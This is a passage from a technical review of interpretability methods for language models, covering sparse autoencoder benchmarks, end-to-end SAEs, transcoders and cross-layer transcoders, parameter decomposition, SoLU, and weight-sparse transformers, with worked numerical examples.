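Whether a gap of 0.03 is real depends on how much the scores vary by chance. In the SAEBench audit discussed earlier, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. A difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.016 on automated interpretability, or 0.035 on the single-latent concept test. If scores varied by a similar amount in the study by Korznikov and colleagues, the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 on interpretability is probably real, but the gap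 between 0.72 and 0.69 on the concept test could be due to chance.

Comparisons between training methods have another source of noise, because training the same SAE twice gives different scores. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three runs of each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and automated interpretability was not one of them. On several measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. The tests also ranked the variants differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08 between tests, compared with 0.44 for SAEs that differed more.

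A gain of a point or two from a single training run may therefore be luck. Averaging over several runs would help, but only if the test measures the right thing. On artificial data, Chanin included a perfect dictionary among the candidates. That dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on one test, which checks whether removing latents removes a misleading correlation. Four of the seven measures that did separate the Matryoshka variants were measures of reconstruction, which can score a wrong dictionary above the correct one when L0 is too low.

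### Giving up some reconstruction for better latents

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs, the clearest attempt to improve latents by accepting somewhat worse reconstruction. Training divides the dictionary into nested groups, such as the first 2,000 latents, the first 4,000 and so on. Each group has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the loss adds up the errors of all the groups.

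The dog example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains the "animal" latent but not the "dog" latent. If the "animal" latent does not fire on dogs, the group reconstructs a dog as zero, with a squared error of 2. If it fires at strength 1, the group reconstructs the dog as p and misses only c, for an error of 1. Unless λ is large, the extra error from not firing outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty, so training favors general latents that fire on every case they cover.

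The smallest groups are also very narrow dictionaries, which makes them prone to hedging. The "animal" latent can lower its group's error further by tilting toward c. Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs show more hedging than ordinary ones, and that weighting the groups differently in the loss improved the balance between hedging and absorption but eliminated neither.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction but scored best on absorption, on the concept and editing tests, and on two tests that remove latents. Chanin advises researchers not to use the two removal tests, but the other results still favor the Matryoshka design. Its advantage often disappeared when more than 200 latents were active.

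Less absorption does not necessarily mean more correct features. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the Matryoshka SAE was one of three designs that recovered under 10 percent of the features. It found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones. No feature in that data depended on another, the way "dog" depends on "animal", so the data could not test the design's main strength. But Korznikov and colleagues also used a public benchmark whose artificial features do form hierarchies, and there the Matryoshka SAE's latents matched the true features less closely than those of the other three designs.

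### Labels and control over the model

If a latent's label describes something the model uses, steering with that latent, which means turning it up, should make the model produce text about it. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity to see whether those with better labels also steered better. They scored labels with the usual automated test. To score steering, they added a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model followed an instruction. A judge then rated the text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

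The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the interpretability and steering scores was about 0.30, so in roughly 65 percent of pairs, the SAE with the better interpretability score also steered better, where chance would give 50 percent. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents. With 520 or more, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero. Describable latents were therefore somewhat more useful for controlling the model, but the interpretability score was a poor guide to which SAE to choose. This fits the earlier finding that a label for what triggers a latent may contain little information about the latent's effect.

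Most latents steered badly, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40. They report that among the selected latents, interpretability was no longer linked to steering scores, with a correlation of −0.07.

That figure compares an SAE's interpretability with its percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score it reached. An SAE that steered well from the start has less room for a large percentage gain, so the correlation could be weak or negative even if its labels remained informative. The figure therefore does not show that labels are irrelevant among the best latents.

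### Different latents from the same model

Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds shared only about 30 percent of their latents. If SAEs found the model's own features, they should share most of them. Matryoshka training does not solve this, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), because it does not guarantee that the same useful latents will return in another run or at another level of sparsity.

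In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference's even with less data. They then looked for a partner in the reference for each latent. A strict match required the encoder and decoder comparisons to give the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

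For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million. Dropping the similarity requirement raised these figures to 67 and 83 percent, but latents matched this way can have quite different meanings. In another SAE for the same model, a latent labeled as being about cancer and other medical topics was matched with one labeled as being about mathematical expressions and code. An analyst using either SAE alone would not have seen this disagreement.

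Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible, instead of sampling at random. This raised the interpretability score in 79 percent of comparisons without requiring more data, but random samples generally gave better reconstruction. The selected activations were unusually large, so the SAE learned from a sample that didn't represent what the model normally computes.

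Unstable latents aren't necessarily noise. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and co-authors found that the latents that change between runs lie in small groups of dimensions that stay the same. Suppose a model uses a plane, and the activations in it favor no particular pair of axes. One SAE might learn directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another might learn directions at 45 and 135. Both have found the plane, but their latents differ, and their labels may too. Gerasimov and co-authors also found that the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, so their effect may be small relative to their number. Even so, an analyst who gives each of them a separate meaning is describing the directions that the SAE happened to learn.

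### Using latents to suggest hypotheses

A defender of SAEs can accept all of this and still argue that latents are useful for suggesting hypotheses, as long as researchers test those hypotheses by other means. An analyst who noticed the "starts with S" latent might guess that the model represents first letters. Training a probe would confirm the guess without relying on the latent's label, and comparing the probe with the latent would show that the latent doesn't fire on "short".

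This is a good defense of SAEs as tools for exploration, but it means that a dictionary should be judged by how many of the resulting hypotheses hold up when tested. An average interpretability score doesn't measure this. If a partly random dictionary gives almost as many plausible labels as a trained one, plausible labels are weak evidence that a dictionary is useful. A dictionary also can't help an analyst form hypotheses about features that have left no trace in its latents. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the features that most SAEs missed were overwhelmingly the rare ones, which an analyst would also be least likely to think of without help.

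## Training units to match behavior or computation

An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct an activation, regardless of how the model uses that activation later. Some of the faults described so far may come from this target rather than from the demand for a few describable latents. Researchers can test this by training units to match the model's behavior or computation instead. If the new units are more faithful at the same sparsity, with equally good labels, then the old target caused the difference. Any unfaithfulness that remains is more likely to come from requiring the units to be describable.

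### SAEs trained on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs for GPT-2 Small to keep the patched model's predictions close to the original's:

loss = KL + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The KL divergence replaces the squared error, and the penalty on the latents' strengths stays. The model's weights are fixed, so training changes only the SAE. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that worsen the model's predictions by similar amounts.

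| Training target | Active latents (L0) | Latents in use | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained on the output needed only 40 percent as many active latents as the ordinary one. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much training data did not noticeably narrow the gap. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

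An SAE can preserve the model's output while changing how the model computes it. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, one for evidence from a country's name and one for evidence from a landmark. The next layer passes each through a ReLU, and a later layer adds them to get the score for "Paris". On "The capital of France is", the model sets them to 3 and 0. An SAE that reconstructs them as 0 and 3 gives the same score, so its KL divergence is zero. But an analyst reading its latents would conclude that the model had recognized a landmark.

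To limit this risk, Braun and colleagues added a third loss term that penalizes differences between the original and patched activations at every later layer. In the example, the next layer holds 3 and 0 in the original model and 0 and 3 in the patched one. The squared error is 18, so the term would penalize the swap. The term would not help if the next layer added the two numbers together, because its activations would then be identical in both models.

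The risk appears to be real. Without the third term, the patched model's activations at later layers were much further from the original's than with an ordinary SAE. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same outputs. With the third term, the activations at later layers were about as close to the original's as with an ordinary SAE, and the latents were similar from one seed to another. Adding the term increased the number of active latents from 27.5 to 36.8.

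Braun and colleagues found that, at similar L0, labels for ordinary SAEs and for SAEs trained with the third term had no difference in average simulation scores. At similar added loss, the SAEs trained with the third term scored higher at two of the three layers tested. The test used only text that strongly activated each latent, which tends to make labels look more accurate than they are. Even so, the ordinary SAE seems to have used many of its active latents to represent parts of the activation that had little effect on the output.

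### A short correction at the end of training

A short end-to-end stage at the end of training may be enough to get most of this gain. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on squared error as usual, then on squared error and KL divergence equally for the last 25 million tokens. This final stage is between 0.5 and 10 percent of a typical training run, and it reduced the added loss by 20 to 50 percent. On Gemma 2 2B, this method matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents. With 20, it did worse and had not fully converged.

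Other corrections worked too, such as adding a small linear layer after the SAE or slightly adjusting the language model around it. Combining them gave little further benefit, so they probably all fixed the same error. Changing the SAE's weights along only two directions per matrix achieved more than half of the improvement. The wrong target therefore explains part of the added loss, and that part is easy to repair, but at least half of the added loss remained.

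Karvonen also compared SAEs trained on KL divergence alone with SAEs trained on the mixture. Their effects on the model's loss were almost identical, but the SAEs trained on KL divergence alone reconstructed activations much less accurately. This is further evidence that a dictionary can preserve the model's output without preserving the activations that produce it.

The effect on the latents is less clear. In ordinary ReLU SAEs, the final stage improved scores for detecting known concepts and editing single facts, but lowered scores on one of the two tests that remove latents. Changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored notably lower than ordinary ones on absorption, editing and both removal tests, despite similar loss. Chanin's audit gives reason to discount the removal tests, but not the absorption or editing tests.

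Karvonen suggests that end-to-end SAEs might be more faithful to the model and also harder to describe. If so, faithfulness and ease of description would be in real conflict. Another possible cause is that end-to-end training has to process whole texts in order, whereas ordinary training can shuffle activations from many texts. The evidence is somewhat against this explanation, because increasing the number of texts per batch from 2 to 32 during the final stage made little difference to the scores. Nobody has yet run a test that distinguishes between the two explanations.

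### Imitating a layer

Even an SAE trained on the output describes only what an activation contains. To see how one latent affects another in a later layer, an analyst has to trace its effect through thousands of MLP neurons, whose responses depend on the rest of the activation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) avoids this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer with few latents active at a time.

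Each transcoder latent reads one direction in the MLP's input and writes one direction to its output. Its direct influence on a later latent is its strength multiplied by a weight that is the same for every text. If it writes (0, 2) and the later latent has input weights (1, 0.5), the weight between them is 0 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. At strength 3, the earlier latent adds 3 to the later one's total.

Imitating a layer is harder than copying an activation, and it can cost accuracy. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), from EleutherAI, compares the two approaches on Pythia 160M. Transcoder latents had better label scores than SAE latents, but replacing the model's activity with the transcoder's output added more loss. EleutherAI then tried a skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output:

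output = sum of active latents + Sx + b

Here x is the input, and S and b are a matrix and a vector learned in training. Skip transcoders had better label scores than SAEs and also added less loss, which seems to remove the trade-off. However, the linear map has no label, and it can handle any part of the layer's work that is proportional to the input, which would otherwise occupy latents on every token. Some of the improvement may therefore come from not requiring part of the computation to be describable, and an analyst who reads only the latents will miss that part.

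### Replacing every MLP at once

With a separate transcoder for each layer, a feature that persists through ten layers can appear as ten latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate output vector for the MLP at that layer and at every later one. An MLP's reconstructed output is the sum of the contributions from all latents at its own layer and earlier layers. Training minimizes the squared error across all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

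They trained one with 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and another with 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent with 88 latents active per token. The second had an error of 21.7 percent with 235 active.

A replacement model runs the original model's attention as usual but replaces every MLP's output with the transcoder's. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Even on these tokens, an analyst needs a closer match to explain what the original did.

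Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. It reuses the attention patterns and normalization factors that the original model computed on that prompt. At every token and layer, it also adds an error node, a fixed vector equal to the part of the MLP's output that the latents don't reconstruct. If one number in that output should be 5 and the active latents supply 3 and 1, the error node supplies 1.

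The local model always reproduces the original's output exactly, however poor the latents are, so the match is not evidence that they are faithful. The local model is used to build an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the likely outputs. Each edge measures how much one node contributes to another. Because attention and normalization are frozen, these contributions add up, so a latent's total before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges.

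Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for text following "(b)", but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

Error nodes leave another gap in the explanation, since they have no labels and no incoming edges. In one case, Haiku refused a prompt, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, that asked for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Auditors are especially interested in unusual prompts like this one, but a transcoder trained on typical text is likely to reconstruct the model's computation on them badly.

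Ameisen and colleagues measure these gaps by calculating how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. On one prompt, this measure, called the replacement score, was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for a set of per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. The completeness score, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for explaining some of a node's inputs, was 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the per-layer set.

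Full graphs are too large to read, so researchers prune them to the most influential nodes. For one acronym prompt, the completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The same latents thus give a less complete account when the graph is pruned so that a person can follow it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem in earlier work by Marks and co-authors, who built circuits from SAE latents. The circuits they interpreted were smaller than the ones they scored and had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

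### Testing a graph on the original model

An edge in the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a latent's contribution inside the original model, often to the negative of its usual value, and check whether later latents and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The graph for "36+59=" shows one path in Haiku for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and left the tens digit unchanged. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The experiments are better evidence for separate paths than for any exact account of the arithmetic.

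A broader test compared the graph's estimates of one latent's influence on another with the effects of removing the first latent from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. The researchers also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew with each layer, and the size of the effects became much less accurate than their direction.

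Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLPs' outputs better but did slightly worse on this test, so reconstruction fidelity can improve while mechanistic faithfulness declines. The tests in the case studies were also coarse. Researchers usually changed whole groups of latents, froze attention, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

Several other groups have since built attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, and Neuronpedia reports that they reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. The findings are therefore unlikely to depend on one company's code, but a bias in the training method would probably show up in every replication.

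### How two steps can become one

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs easier to read by shortening paths, but this may also bias the graphs. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. The per-layer graph included a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents in layer 1. Merging them would be harmless if the model only repeats the same feature. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph did not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter graph is unfaithful if the original model works this way.

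*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the training method rewards this kind of error. A longer blog post by the same group, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, sets out the argument using a toy model with four inputs, each either 1 or −1. The model outputs 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. It works in two steps:

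- Layer 0 computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1).
- Layer 1 computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A faithful transcoder would use two latents in layer 0, for e and g, and one in layer 1, for i.

A single latent in layer 0 could replace all three. Its strength would be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 on this input and 0 on the other 15. It would write 1 to both e and g in layer 0 and, using its second output vector, write 1 directly to i in layer 1. Every output would be correct, but the second step would be missing.

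The researchers' transcoder took a similar shortcut. Given enough latents and a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly with eight latents in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Four detected the input combinations whose answer is 1. The other four detected when a pair of inputs was equal and canceled the corresponding intermediate values. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model kept both steps.

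Training favors the shortcut because of the sparsity penalty. For each active latent, the penalty depends on the latent's strength multiplied by the length of its concatenated output vectors. In the example, the shortcut latent's concatenated vector is (1, 1, 1), which has length √3, or about 1.7. The three faithful latents each have an output vector of length 1, for a total of 3. The penalty also levels off as this product grows, so additional outputs add even less to it.

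A shortcut that uses a lookup table for a complex computation would need a huge number of latents. The penalty applies only to active latents, so even a large table adds little to it as long as few entries are active at once. The size of the dictionary still limits the size of the table, and the researchers accept that shortcuts may be impractical for many computations in language models.

### Whether the missing step matters

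A commenter on the blog post argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that a circuit is supposed to show how the model reached its answer, and that two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input. In their toy model, for example, four one-step latents like the one above, one for each combination that should give 1, produce the correct final answer for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions that never appeared in training.

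An intervention reveals the difference. If a researcher sets e to 0 after layer 0, the original model's answer becomes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, while the shortcut still gives 1 because it does not use e. An auditor could use either description to predict the answer, but would need the faithful one to learn whether a model works through an intermediate step, or to block that step.

The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in layer 0 as in later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, latents in the first two layers accounted for nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs, while contributions in per-layer graphs were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

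The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software license, where "sublicense, and/or" precedes "sell". In the cross-layer graph, "sell" seemed to come almost directly from memorized tokens. The per-layer graph also contained general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Turning them down made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell" in the real license, and shifted its predictions toward forms such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented license.

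These results suggest that Gemma uses a general representation of verb form, which the cross-layer graph leaves out. The researchers don't consider this settled, because the per-layer transcoders could have added an intermediate step that Gemma doesn't use. Per-layer transcoders are not faithful by default either, since Olah found a memorizing latent in a single-layer transcoder.

The simplest repair would be to penalize a latent's output vector for each layer separately. In the toy example, this would raise the shortcut's penalty from 1.7 to about 2.4 (√2 for layer 0 plus 1 for layer 1), still below the faithful latents' 3. The researchers had not tested this when they wrote the post. A commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. Letting each latent write only to the next few layers would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce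 the compute needed for training, but it would still allow shorter ones.

Olah suggests training transcoders to match a layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value example, penalizing the mismatch removed the memorizing latent, although some of the other latents remained slightly misaligned. Computing the full table for a large model would take a lot of computation, but training can use an estimate of the mismatch based on random directions.

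In principle, the same penalty would detect the two-step shortcut, since the real layer 1 responds to a change in e and the shortcut does not. Olah tested the penalty only on a one-layer toy model and does not recommend matching the Jacobian exactly in real models. If features are in superposition, some of the Jacobian reflects interference between them, which a transcoder should not copy.

### Dividing the model's own weights

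Transcoders learn new weights that imitate the model's. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's existing weights into pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) requires that the pieces sum to the original weights, that as few as possible be needed on any given input, and that each be as simple as possible.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces the computation the method needs by using pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. Suppose a weight matrix turns the activation (x, y) into (2y, 3x). One piece can read x and write (0, 3x), and another can read y and write (2y, 0). The two pieces add up to the whole matrix. On the activation (1, 0), the second piece outputs zero, so removing it should not change the output.

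A separate network predicts each piece's importance on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies the piece by a random number between its importance and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can be anywhere from absent to fully present. Training rewards low importance but also requires the output to stay the same. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy models, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to transformers.

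Bushnaq and colleagues developed the 2026 version for language models. During training, they remove pieces at random and also search for the combination of removals that does the most damage. They put any part of the weights that the pieces don't cover into a leftover piece, so the total always equals the model's weights exactly. Unlike an error node, the leftover has to be removable, and training keeps it small.

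Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix, so none can write from the input of one layer straight to the output of a later one, as the cross-layer shortcut did. Requiring the pieces to add up exactly to the model's weights doesn't make them meaningful, because splitting every weight into two halves would also meet that requirement. Whether the pieces are meaningful depends mostly on the tests of which pieces the model needs. Even with these tests, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs in some decompositions that a single piece took part in two unrelated computations. They added a penalty on frequently used pieces to discourage this.

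The largest model they decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters. About 28 million of those are outside the table of token vectors, which they did not decompose. They report that the pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents and less prone to splitting one feature into several. The method also worked on attention, which the transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* do not cover. Many of the attention pieces spanned several heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. As a proof of concept, the researchers used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

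They also compared their decomposition with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. The decomposition added less loss at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active units per module, active units per MLP or total active parameters. But they had trained the decomposition on the model's output and the transcoders on each layer's activations. When they trained the methods on matching targets, the decomposition no longer did better overall, although it still did better when the test differed from the training target.

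The result of the first comparison therefore seems to come more from the training target than from the use of the model's own weights. Sparsity still caused a loss with the better target, since the selected pieces alone recovered only 12 percent of the training compute.

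## Models built to be readable

SAEs and transcoders describe a model after training, so the description can differ from the model. A developer can instead design the model so that its own neurons, weights or channels are easy to describe. These units are faithful by construction, in the sense that the model itself computes with them and an analyst has nothing to reconstruct. But keeping them simple makes the model predict text less well than an unrestricted model of the same size, or need more computation to do as well.

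An explanation can be unfaithful even when the units are faithful, because an analyst still has to select the units behind a behavior and label them, and can get either step wrong. The model may also learn to do part of its computation in places the labels do not cover.

### Softmax linear units

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the nonlinear function in the MLPs of language models with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. A ReLU treats each neuron separately, whereas SoLU makes the neurons in a layer compete:

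SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns the neurons' totals into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the share going to the largest totals. Each neuron's strength is its total multiplied by its share.

Suppose a SoLU layer has 100 neurons. One feature gives a single neuron a total of 4 and leaves the rest at 0, and that neuron fires at 1.42. Another feature gives each of four neurons a total of 2 and leaves the rest at 0. Both vectors of totals have length 4, but each of the four neurons fires at only 0.12, so their output vector has length 0.24. SoLU therefore passes on the concentrated feature about six times as strongly, which favors giving important features their own neurons during training.

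To test this, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons per model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They looked at text on which a neuron was highly active and judged whether they could quickly form a clear hypothesis about the neuron. They could do so for 35 percent of the neurons in ordinary models and 60 percent in models with SoLU.

SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The researchers made up the loss by adding a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, after the SoLU. They later suspected that this worked partly by allowing superposition again. In the example, when no single neuron fires strongly, the LayerNorm enlarges the four weak strengths until they have as much influence as one strong neuron would. An analyst looking at the strengths before the LayerNorm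 would see only small numbers. So SoLU gave more neurons clear labels, but it may also have made the remaining features harder to find than in an ordinary model.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted a model's connections instead. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from every coordinate, or channel, of the residual stream. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to a few channels. Using a feature spread over many channels would take up many of these limited connections, because a neuron would need a separate one for each channel.

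The models were trained on Python code. After every training update, the procedure kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It usually reduced the number of weights it kept gradually over the first half of training. It also limited activations, but much less strictly, leaving about one in four nonzero.

To test whether the models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to continue with ".add" if a variable was defined earlier as a set, or "+=" if it was defined as a string.

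For each task, a pruning procedure searches for the smallest part of the model that can perform it. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and the procedure gives each node an on-off switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. The procedure adjusts the switches to reduce both the number of nodes and the loss on the task. The target loss is 0.15 nats, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. Gao and colleagues measure the size of the resulting circuit by its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

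Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When the researchers removed only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the model depended on those nodes.

Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights shrank the circuits but worsened its predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights shrank the circuits and improved its predictions. Greater width can therefore improve the trade-off between capability and circuit size, just as a larger dictionary can improve an SAE at the same L0. But longer training generally improved predictions and made circuits larger, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

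Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, partly because scattered nonzero weights don't fit the dense format that chips process fastest. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to pretrain a special model a downside, accepted because it makes the circuits so clean.

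### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the model's earliest MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. The quote detector is positive for both single and double marks, while the quote type classifier is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

A later attention head uses both signals. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies values mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. In this head, the quote detector supplies the key and the type classifier supplies the value, while the query is nearly constant. The head therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching closing mark.

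As an invented example, suppose the text has 20 tokens, and the opening mark gets a match score of 6 while the others get 0. Softmax then gives the opening mark about 95 percent of the head's attention. If the opening mark is single, with a type value of −1, the head copies about −0.95, which the output weights turn into a higher score for a closing single mark. A double mark would give about +0.95 and the opposite result.

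Unlike an attribution graph, this account has no error nodes and does not take the attention pattern as given, but it covers only one task. The task uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the circuit's main components to the rest of the network. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on all kinds of training text, only some had exactly one meaning.

Their best evidence of understanding comes from a different circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. A nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens has the same average as a flat list with one in 20, so the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. As the circuit also implied, an unmatched bracket in a code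 comment caused the sparse model to close a flat list with two brackets. A description that only fit the original examples probably would not have predicted either error.

### Why a small circuit can still mislead

Gao and colleagues use a circuit's size as a stand-in for how well a person can understand it, and they acknowledge that the two differ. A node in a small circuit may take part in several unrelated tasks, or exactly how strongly it activates may carry information that a label such as "quote detector" leaves out. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. More complex behavior might require circuits too large for anyone to follow.

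A small circuit may also compute the answer differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that they have smaller circuits. One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori then swapped in a nonsense task, where the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit that did it with over 95 percent accuracy, using about 30 nodes where the real task needed about 10.

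Pruning can achieve this because deleting nodes changes what the remaining ones do. In one circuit for the real task, an attention head attended evenly to the text, but in the full model it focused on the name. The circuit still worked because pruning kept only the value nodes that respond to names. Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed, such as one that detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

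Another experiment tested whether circuits generalize as the model does. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, so it must usually have matched the first name. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave the right answer almost no probability on these sentences.

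Drori points out that these results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages might have made the circuits more faithful but also much larger, with about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. To pass, the result must stay the same when a supposedly irrelevant node takes any value it has on ordinary text, not just its average, and when values with the same supposed meaning are swapped for one another. The weights in a sparse model are faithful by definition, but a claim that twelve nodes explain a behavior needs the same kind of testing as a claim about SAE latents.

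### Bridges to an ordinary model

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

Training rewards accurate conversion in both directions. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and penalizes them if their predictions differ from the dense model's. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 ways to choose which model runs each block, but training uses only the hybrids that switch once.

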